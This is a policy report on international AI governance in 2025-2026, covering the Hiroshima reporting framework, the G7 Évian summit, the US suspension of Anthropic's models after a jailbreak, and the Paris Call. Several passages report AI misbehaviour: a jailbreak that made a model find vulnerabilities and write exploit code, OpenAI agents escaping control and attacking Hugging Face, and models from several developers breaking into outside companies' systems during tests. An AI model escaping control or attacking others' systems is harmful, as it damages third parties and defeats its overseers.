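Researchers at the University of Tokyo studied why companies take part. They interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies plus four American ones, and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. According to the OECD's account of the interviews, companies were writing for five audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. They also objected when the researchers proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Their objection is understandable, but the scheme's stated purpose includes making companies comparable. The researchers learned little about why other companies stayed away, because they spoke only to those that had chosen to report.

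Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, received 110 responses to a survey, and interviewed people who had designed the reporting framework, worked at AI companies or represented civil society. Researchers were the largest group in the survey, and about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail. The survey therefore tells us more about how outsiders see the framework than about what it does inside companies.

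An analysis of the reports found that thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details about specific models, and one concentrated on models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or piloted ones, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates when describing their safety tests. Some small firms used the report partly as advertising.

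Bogen and colleagues also found that the companies under the most scrutiny, which were best able to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail and pointed to their own policy documents instead. The researchers attribute this partly to the questions. A company asked whether it has a privacy policy will usually answer that it does.

Version 2.0 has made it possible to count some of what organisations report. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, Russo and Choi analysed the 31 reports from the latest round. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This could be an important gap, given that agents have already attacked outside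 companies. But organisations chose what to describe, so the other 18 may do such assessments without having mentioned them.

### How good is the case for self-reporting?

The 2025 reports offer little evidence for supporters' argument that a common questionnaire makes companies comparable, because companies answered about different things at very different lengths. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 help, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* names easier comparison as one of the revision's main benefits. But the tick-boxes only make companies' claims easier to compare. Two developers can both tick "independent third-party red teaming" when one hired a consultant for two days and the other gave a specialist team three months.

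A better argument for self-reporting is that it requires little of companies. They can take part without letting anyone into their offices or handing over secrets, which is probably why fierce competitors have all agreed to do it. Anthropic's report is ten pages of mostly links, which suggests that a large company with published policies can report quickly. Bogen and colleagues heard that it is harder for small companies, which may lack the staff and policy knowledge. Better evidence may come from version 2.0, which has an optional question about how much staff time and money the organisation spends on compliance.

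Filling in the form can also help an organisation discover that nobody is responsible for a particular risk, or that two departments follow different policies. Bogen and colleagues report benefits of this kind, but their evidence is largely what participants said, and the published reports don't show which practices a company changed as a result.

Some supporters hope the framework will become more influential. An article published by the OECD compares it to the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, whose rules gradually became reference points for everyone. But a network operator that ignores the internet's technical standards soon can't connect its equipment to anyone else's, whereas a developer that ignores the Hiroshima code can sell its models as before. Mistral and Amazon pledged to report but missed the October round, and the only visible consequence is their absence from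 the list of companies that reported.

The reports themselves support well the objections that companies choose what to tell and that outsiders get no access. These objections don't show that the answers are false. None of the studies caught a company lying in its report, but none was designed to, since the researchers had only the reports, a survey and interviews.

Self-reporting could plausibly become the basis for audits where companies make specific claims, as OpenAI did about GPT-4o, because an auditor can test them. As a modest first step, Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent party has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. They also want companies to separate existing measures from planned ones and to put their answers in the report instead of linking to pages that may change.

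Law may push companies in the same direction sooner than the G7 does. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice, and it covers many of the same topics as the HAIP questions on risk and security. A regulator with legal powers can demand the records behind such a document, whereas the OECD cannot compel a developer to share the records behind its HAIP report.

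## What the Évian summit of June 2026 agreed on AI

The G7 leaders met in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026 and adopted nine joint statements, none of them devoted to AI. They discussed AI with technology executives at a working lunch on the last day, and most of the reported results on AI come from what people said after that lunch. The agreed texts contain much less, and a phrase in them about child safety can be mistaken for a promise to test frontier models.

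### The ministers' declaration of 29 May

The G7 digital and technology ministers had met in Paris less than three weeks earlier and issued a declaration with "secure" AI as its first priority (G7, 2026). They acknowledged that people could misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

The G7 leaders' response was modest. They praised the revised questionnaire for the Hiroshima code and promised to "initiate discussions" during France's presidency on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to understand and compare. The discussions would include the OECD and members of the International Network, which links government AI testing bodies.

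Comparability is a sensible place to start. If British testers rate a model's cyber abilities as high and Japanese testers rate them as moderate, a third government needs to know whether the teams found different things or just used different scales. But the ministers did not say what the discussions should produce, and they could keep the promise by holding a single meeting before the end of the year.

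Even this declaration was hard to agree on. The energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States, and the final text covers it only in terms of energy consumption, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. The published version has two unmatched closing brackets in a sentence about energy. Negotiators put brackets around wording they have not yet agreed on, so these are probably left over from the negotiations.

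### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend against cyberattacks.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both versions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

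The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

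The episode shows that testing before release may not settle arguments about safety. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, in an effort that took thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and the company had warned at the launch that narrower ones would probably exist. The US government then restricted the model over what seems to have been a narrow jailbreak. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model came off the market, so the test results could not settle whether this one was serious enough.

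Access returned in stages. On 26 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

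It is less clear when foreign organisations got Mythos 5 back. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, without mentioning those partners.

Anthropic made several changes and promises as part of the settlement. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised the US government:

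- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, for independent testing before release;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and compute for joint research.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four proposed criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

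These promises are more specific about outside testing than anything the G7 leaders adopted at Évian. But Anthropic made them to one government, and they gave the other G7 members no rights.

### Why the summit turned to access

The US order made no exception for allies, so a French hospital's security team lost access on the same terms as a hostile intelligence service would have. The order came on a Friday evening, and the summit began the following Monday.

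Before the order, selected organisations in more than 15 countries had already used Anthropic's Mythos to scan their computer systems for weaknesses, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Some of them worked in healthcare, communications, power and water.

On his way to the summit, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the US recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). He also argued that nobody would buy US AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment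 (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

Access also affects verification, because evaluators cannot test a model they are not allowed to use. Read literally, the order covered the British government's testers, who had examined Fable's safeguards weeks earlier. The EU was also seeking access to Mythos to study its implications. If the United States can withdraw a model from all foreigners overnight, foreign governments can test American models only as long as it lets them.

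The order probably also weakened the other members' bargaining position, because it is hard to demand the right to inspect American companies while asking the American government for permission to use their products. The other members do have some leverage as customers, so Macron's argument about sales was reasonable.

### The lunch of 17 June

The official theme of the lunch was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Twelve technology executives received invitations, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). They included:

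- Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind;
- Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce;
- the heads of Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (United Kingdom);
- Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, from India, one of the guest countries.

President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. The US secretary of state, the treasury secretary and Lutnick, whose department had imposed the controls on Anthropic, also attended.

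Amodei and Hassabis both proposed US-led international cooperation on AI, according to two anonymous people with knowledge of the meeting cited by CNBC (Nicol-Schwarz 2026). One of them said that Amodei wanted the cooperation to cover structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and shared work on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

Altman's proposal was somewhat different, and it is better documented because OpenAI released his words. He called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what AI can do and what risks it poses, and give countries a place to cooperate. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes the call for a US-led coalition to all three executives, but Nicol-Schwarz attributes it only to Amodei and Hassabis.

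The two proposals would lead to different kinds of checking. To run Amodei's coalition, governments would need to know who is buying chips and who is using the models. Altman's forum would need agreed tests and people to run them. Testing standards also seem unlikely to be accepted globally if China has no say in them.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then brought the proposals closer together by telling reporters that the United States would lead the work on standards. He also said that creating the standards would be a "pathway" to continued use of frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

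That link could give the standards some force, since a country that broke them might lose access to the best American models. Existing G7 promises on AI have no comparable penalty. But the United States would control the penalty, and the other members could not use it against the United States.

Two of Nicol-Schwarz's sources said Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. Carney's office did not immediately respond to CNBC. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported the story under a headline that ended "and Canada said yes", which goes further than the evidence, because Carney could accept that the United States could lead a coalition without agreeing to join it. Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries build an alternative to the big AI developers. Constantin also reported that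 the lunch produced no binding commitments.

Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said that people had to be careful with AI, but he did not endorse a coalition in the published remarks. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, gave what may be the most accurate short account of the lunch when he told the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something".

### What became of the "trusted partners"

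The other, narrower idea at the summit was for the United States to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from its ban on foreign users, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), which cited three diplomatic sources. Representatives of several countries had raised the idea with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June.

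A diplomat told Reuters that the trusted partners could be countries or companies (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), which left an important point open. If France were a trusted partner, any French bank could presumably use the models, whereas if the partners were companies, American officials could vet each bank and refuse any they disliked.

On 17 June Macron predicted progress on access "in coming weeks". Access returned within two weeks, when the United States lifted its controls on Anthropic's models by its own decision rather than through a G7 scheme. This removed the most urgent reason for such a scheme. Lutnick's letter of 26 June did use the phrase "trusted partners", but the first organisations to benefit were American.

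Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the US government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI had agreed to this under pressure from the administration. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default. So a form of trusted access existed by the end of June, but the United States was running it alone.

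In late June the EU and several of its governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted only in some cases.

The policy was still unsettled in August. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a separate US programme that offers groups of companies financing support and preferential export licensing to sell American AI abroad. The programme could become an important channel for access, but its details were still unknown. There is no sign that the trusted partners scheme discussed at Évian came into force as a G7 arrangement.

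### What the leaders adopted

The nine statements covered geopolitical issues, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical materials, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. All the leaders agreed to each of them.

The growth statement has one paragraph that deals with frontier AI. In G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders make three requests:

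1. Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in finance, while considering productivity and labour markets. They should do so in coordination with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies.
2. The G7 cyber expert group, which works on cybersecurity in the financial sector, should "as appropriate" share more information and identify best practices in light of recent frontier models.
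3. Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups should talk to each other more.

Stargardter reported that the leaders would task officials with "assessing" the impact of frontier models. In the text itself, the leaders only ask the finance ministers and central bankers to discuss it, and nobody has to publish an assessment. The cyber group is asked to share only "as appropriate", so it can decide how much to share. None of the three requests has a deadline or any check.

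The leaders were more demanding elsewhere in the same statement. They called on the International Monetary Fund and the OECD to "monitor and report on" how the domestic policies of major economies contribute to global imbalances in trade and investment. This is still far from an inspection, but two outside bodies would examine what governments are doing and publish what they find. The leaders did not ask the OECD to do something similar on AI, although they could have.

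Several things could explain the lack of a separate AI statement. The American order came only three days before the summit, when the leaders' negotiators had probably drafted most of the texts. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) reports that European officials had also been pessimistic about getting joint statements on the most contentious subjects. Macron may have preferred nine unanimous texts to a fight over a tenth. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judged that France had achieved as much as anyone could have expected, but far less than the world needed.

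### "Impartial evaluations and common standards"

Bitter quotes the leaders' agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The wording sounds like a promise that outsiders will test frontier models.

The phrase comes from the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors. Bitter's quotation leaves out the end of the sentence, where the leaders say the evaluations are meant "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety".

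The sentence is also only an observation that science and policymaking benefit from shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards. The leaders make their commitment two sentences later, when they write that they will work with "relevant stakeholders" to support this research and these evaluations. They do not name anyone to do this work or require companies to cooperate.

The text covers some tests of frontier models, because children use chatbots built on them. A study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm when it talks to a 14-year-old would fit the leaders' description, but a test of whether the same chatbot can help someone break into a power company's network would not. The leaders' call does not provide for any evaluation of this second kind of danger, which was the subject of the order against Anthropic.

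Unlike the growth statement's requests on AI, the call on minors has a deadline. The leaders asked their ministers to meet regularly and to assess the progress of "this work" by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether "this work" means the research and evaluations or only the child safety principles the ministers had adopted in May. Either way, the ministers would be assessing work they are partly responsible for.

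### Macron's planned platform

Macron described a more ambitious result at the closing press conference. He said a number of democracies would build a platform over the coming months to set common standards and share what they learn about threats to cybersecurity and security more broadly (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said. Ministers were due to meet in September to finalise the work, and some leaders would also meet.

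Neither the growth statement nor the call on minors mentions this platform. The closest agreed text is the ministers' promise in May to start discussions on comparing risk assessment frameworks, which is much weaker than a plan to set common standards.

Macron's account has some support. Lehane also said that countries and AI companies were "coalescing" around a forum for democracies to work on safety standards, and Gomez recalled several proposals for working together. These statements are good evidence that people at the lunch discussed the idea and broadly liked it, but weaker evidence of an agreement, because the participants described the idea differently. Lehane said the United States would lead, while Macron did not name a leader and had just spent three days trying to reduce Europe's dependence on American decisions.

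Macron also gave the platform the purpose of regulating frontier models better, so that they did not fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes or people who could threaten other countries' security. That has little to do with verification, because a government could pursue it through export controls without checking whether its own companies test their models properly. Common standards could eventually help with such checks, but Macron did not say what they would cover, who would apply them or what would happen to a company that ignored them. That left much of the substance to the ministers' meeting planned for September.

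### The reported outcomes compared

The table includes the ministers' May declaration because it is the only agreed text from this period that promises work on comparing AI risk assessments in general.

| Reported outcome | Basis | Who must act | By when | Check attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions on comparing AI risk assessment frameworks | Agreed text, ministers | G7 digital ministers, with the OECD and members of the International Network | During France's presidency, which ends in December 2026 | None |
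| Discussion of AI's opportunities and risks, including in finance | Agreed text, leaders | Finance ministers and central bank governors | No date | None |
| More information sharing and best practices on frontier AI and cybersecurity | Agreed text, leaders | G7 cyber expert group, "as appropriate" | No date | None |
| More dialogue on cybersecurity | Agreed text, leaders | Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups | No date | None |
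| Support for research and impartial evaluations of AI's effect on minors' safety | Agreed text, leaders | G7 governments, with "relevant stakeholders" | Ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026, though possibly only on their principles | Ministers review their own work |
| Platform of democracies to set common standards | Host's account, from Macron | Ministers and several leaders | Ministers to finalise in September 2026 | None described |
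| US-led coalition on AI rules and standards | Press report by Nicol-Schwarz, plus Lehane's public remarks | United States, with willing partners | No date | None described, though Lehane linked standards to continued access |
| "Trusted partners" scheme for access to US models | Press report by Reuters, from anonymous diplomats | US government | Macron expected progress on access "in coming weeks" | None described |

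## The ministers' statement of October 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026

At Évian, Macron had said that ministers would meet in September to finalise a platform of democracies for common AI standards. By September, several AI companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the talks that autumn focused far more on incidents than the summit had. The talks produced a chair's statement from the G7's digital ministers in October and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which some governments and companies signed in November. Both texts support sharing warnings about serious incidents, but neither creates a system for sharing them.

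### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July after escaping the company's control. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

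A developer that finds such a mistake in its own test network could usefully warn its competitors, who run similar tests and may have made the same mistake. No G7 text required it to do so or specified whom it should tell. Under the Hiroshima code, developers are asked only to work towards reporting incidents.

### Canada's proposed technology stability board

On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to G7 counterparts about setting up an international "technology stability board" to evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had also discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday, and Carney had said that week that a global body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

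The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers to the world's financial system and to coordinate national authorities. Its recommendations have no legal force, but its members review one another's progress in following them. National supervisors, not the Board, examine individual banks.

Carney's comparison and Solomon's description suggest two different organisations. A board like the financial one could compare countries' rules and embarrass the slower governments with a small staff and no access to models. A board that evaluates models before launch would need expert testers, a lot of compute, and either developers' permission or a legal right of access to their models. Someone would also have to decide what happens when the board finds a model dangerous and the developer still wants to launch it. BNN Bloomberg's report gives no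 details of the board's members, powers or budget.

Canada made a smaller but more definite arrangement with the United Kingdom three weeks later. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will hold regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will also "explore" swapping staff and coordinating evaluations, and they plan to share more information, using the Five Eyes intelligence partnership for sensitive reports.

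The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other G7 members (France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and the EU do not belong. If governments send their most serious AI warnings through intelligence partnerships, a G7 alert system may carry only the less sensitive ones.

### What the ministers discussed on 20 October

The G7 digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October, chaired by the French minister. Their discussion of AI security produced a chair's statement rather than a joint declaration. This account relies on 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news report based on the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation of the statement.

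The statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second covers deliberate misuse, both for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The summer's incidents belong mainly to the first group, since no outsider misused a model.

The ministers then discussed measures that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life. The statement specifies that this includes the time before a model goes on the market, which matters because a rule that began at launch would have missed incidents during testing. But these are measures developers "could" take, and 春夏冬 does not report any specific measure that the ministers recommended.

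On incidents, the chair's statement is clearer about the aim than about the means. It calls for G7 members to take a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about both risks and incidents. To get there, it recommends building on what already exists:

- national bodies in the G7 countries and the International Network;
- international and European standards organisations, namely ISO and IEC, ETSI, and CEN-CENELEC;
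- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
- the Hiroshima Reporting Framework.

Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. 春夏冬's account includes neither Canada's board nor Macron's platform for common standards. The international platform that France proposed at the meeting was for scientific cooperation on online risks to minors.

春夏冬 argues that relying on existing work suits Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process in 2023. A new institution would start a contest over who designs and leads it, whereas Japan can bring a scheme it already runs to existing institutions. Reuse also saves time. The drawback is that existing bodies gain no new powers. The Reporting Framework, for example, does not require companies to say how many incidents they have had.

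### Four channels and a possible fifth

A footnote to the chair's statement names four G7 channels that already deal with parts of the problem:

1. the Digital and Technology Working Group;
2. the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies and centres;
3. the Cyber Expert Group, whose members come from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks;
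4. the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track under the French presidency.

Suppose a model under test in one G7 country breaks into the computers of a bank in another. The bank's supervisor would probably take the incident to the Cyber Expert Group, while the national cybersecurity agency would take it to the Cybersecurity Working Group. If the two governments disagreed about who was responsible, their diplomats might raise it in the Ise-Shima group. The digital ministries, which deal with AI developers most often, sit in a fourth group. Each group could have part of the information for days before anyone combined it.

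The ministers therefore considered, as one of several options, a dedicated high-level group to coordinate between the tracks, including during serious, fast-moving events. They did not decide to create it, and no known announcement since then has done so. The Paris Call, which followed 20 days later, does not include the group in its list of the earlier efforts it builds on.

Such a group would be worth having even without power over companies, because in an emergency it helps a great deal to know which official to phone in each capital. But it could pass on only what its members already knew, and they would still depend on developers to report most incidents.

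### The Paris meeting of 9 November

Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some in Paris and some by video, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The French presidency's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the main participants, including the leaders of eight other countries, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also attended. The presidency presented the meeting as a continuation of the June lunch at Évian.

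The Paris Call came out of this meeting. Several G7 members did not sign it and some countries outside the group did, so it is not a G7 text. Unlike the Hiroshima code, it was signed by companies as well as governments.

The Paris Call credits earlier efforts including the Hiroshima process, the Évian meeting, a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September, and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In the last of these, leaders from more than 20 countries asked on 21 September for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. Carney signed it. France did not, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (2026), although Macron's Paris Call credits it.

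### The first commitment: a common framework for evaluation

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Government of the Netherlands, first commits policymakers, researchers and developers to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework is to focus particularly on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks from models that act more autonomously or pursue goals their developers did not intend.

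The Paris Call promises more than the G7 ministers did in May, when they agreed to start discussions on comparing risk assessment frameworks. But the Call sets no deadline for the framework and does not name anyone to write it. The framework is to build "on existing frameworks", so a signatory can argue that its current methods should be the starting point.

The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The exception for sensitive findings is reasonable, because nobody should publish instructions for making a nerve agent that a model produced during a test. But each signatory decides what is sensitive. A developer could withhold an embarrassing result by claiming that it would help attackers, and outsiders could not tell whether the security concern was genuine.

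The repository's contents are also undecided. It "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. A repository with only the protocols and tools would help other testers but would not show how any particular model had performed.

### The second commitment: responsibility

The second commitment begins with the strictest sentence in the Call. In it, the signatories commit, without the qualifier "where appropriate", to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent outside evaluation.

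The standards, however, are those that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. Developers are therefore promising to obey the law where a binding one already exists, as in the EU, but they have nothing to comply with in a country that has no standards. Two developers could both keep this promise while following very different rules.

A later paragraph, addressed to developers of frontier models, is looser about outside evaluation. Developers commit to support it subject to five qualifiers:

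- **"Where appropriate".** The text does not say who judges this, so in practice the developer decides whether a model needs an outside evaluation.
- **"Proportionate to the risk".** A developer that considers its model fairly safe can offer a short evaluation with little access. This is somewhat circular, since the evaluation is supposed to help establish how risky the model is.
- **"Qualified".** The Call sets no qualifications, and a developer can turn away evaluators it considers unqualified.
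- **"As appropriate".** The phrase comes up a second time, later in the same sentence, and gives the developer discretion over how the evaluation happens as well as whether it does.
- **"Consistent with existing practices and arrangements".** A developer that lets outsiders question a model for a week can carry on doing that, and one with no arrangements at all can say that it has none to be consistent with.

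The developers' promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks has only one such qualifier, the word "known". It matters because a developer that never tests for a danger has no known risk to disclose.

The promise on shutdowns is stronger. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down model operations during training and internal use as well as after release. Many earlier promises covered only the release of a model.

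The main qualifier is "within their control". A developer can switch off the computers it runs or rents, but not copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. It might also be unable to stop an agent that had escaped onto someone else's machines, which is when a shutdown would matter most. The Call also lists "restrictions" and "pauses" as examples of such mechanisms, so a developer could count something much milder than a full shutdown. Developers promise to have the mechanism but don't say what would make them use it.

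A related paragraph covers the removal of a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, which edits the model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models, but they do not commit to any measure against it. A stronger commitment may not have been possible with Mistral and Hugging Face among the signatories, since open-weight models are central to both companies' business.

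Developers commit to "working on" a clear management structure with independent oversight. They only recognise the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new capabilities, internal red-teaming, and reporting lines that protect their researchers. Governments likewise recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible after large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but do not promise to pass any.

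### The third commitment: alerts and whistleblowers

The signatories say they are committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems. The Call describes rapid alert systems as "essential", but the signatories do not promise to set one up.

The operative paragraph is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, so that they classify incidents the same way and share timely information about serious ones. Reports could pass between companies, between governments, or from companies to governments. The signatories also see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and what it might cover.

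If a signatory's model attacked another company in January 2027, the Paris Call would not settle whom the developer should tell, how soon, or whether the attack was serious enough to report. A developer that waited three months would miss the deadlines in the EU's code of practice but could plausibly claim to have respected the Call, since nobody has defined "timely".

The range of events is at least broad, covering cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and "precursor signals", which are signs that serious harm may be coming. A test in which a model tried and failed to reach the internet could qualify. Such near misses are useful to other developers because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but they are also the easiest incidents for a company to keep quiet.

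The firmest promise in this part concerns whistleblowers. Governments "commit to offer" them secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The concern must be about "systemic risks" and the person must have "reasonable grounds", so an employee who reported a falsified test might have to show that the test bore on a systemic risk. This promise is still the part of the Call closest to verification, because whistleblowers are one of the few sources of evidence that a developer does not control. A government could set up the channel within weeks, but protecting the people who use it may require a change in the law.

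### The missing word

The published versions of the Call differ on verification. The Dutch text says that the discussions revealed the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The French presidency's English version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists the same four items. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first three but omits verification.

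France was the host, so its version is the best guide to the official text. The Canadian version may be an older draft, since it apparently went online about an hour before the Élysée's English version. But Canadian officials edited the page later that evening, and the word is still missing. There is no evidence that Canada objected to the word.

The difference has little practical effect, because "verification" appears only in the introduction, as one of several things the participants considered urgent. None of the three commitments mentions it or assigns anyone to verify anything. Still, anyone who wanted to hold Canada to "verification" would first have to find out which text Carney signed.

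### Who signed

The lists of signatories differ more seriously. The Canadian page lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch page, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada had said the Call was open to new endorsements, so the three might have joined overnight.

But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch page appeared. The nine governments on the Dutch list are the host and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so Dutch officials may have listed every government present as a signatory. Until Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom confirm that they signed, six is the safer number.

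The table shows where this leaves the G7. The companies are those on the Canadian list, grouped by the country where they are based.

| G7 member | Took part on 9 November | On the Canadian list | On the Dutch list | Companies that signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cohere |
| France | Yes, as host | Yes | Yes | Mistral AI |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Sakana AI (absent from the Dutch list) |
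| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | Synthesia |
| United States | Yes, through Bessent | No | No | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Germany | Not among those named | No | No | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | Not among those named | No | No | Domyn |
| EU | Not among those named | No | No | None |

At least one company from each of the seven countries signed, but the governments of Germany, Italy and the United States are on neither list. The EU is also missing, although it has the most detailed AI law of any G7 member. China did not sign, so neither of the two leading AI powers has endorsed the Call.

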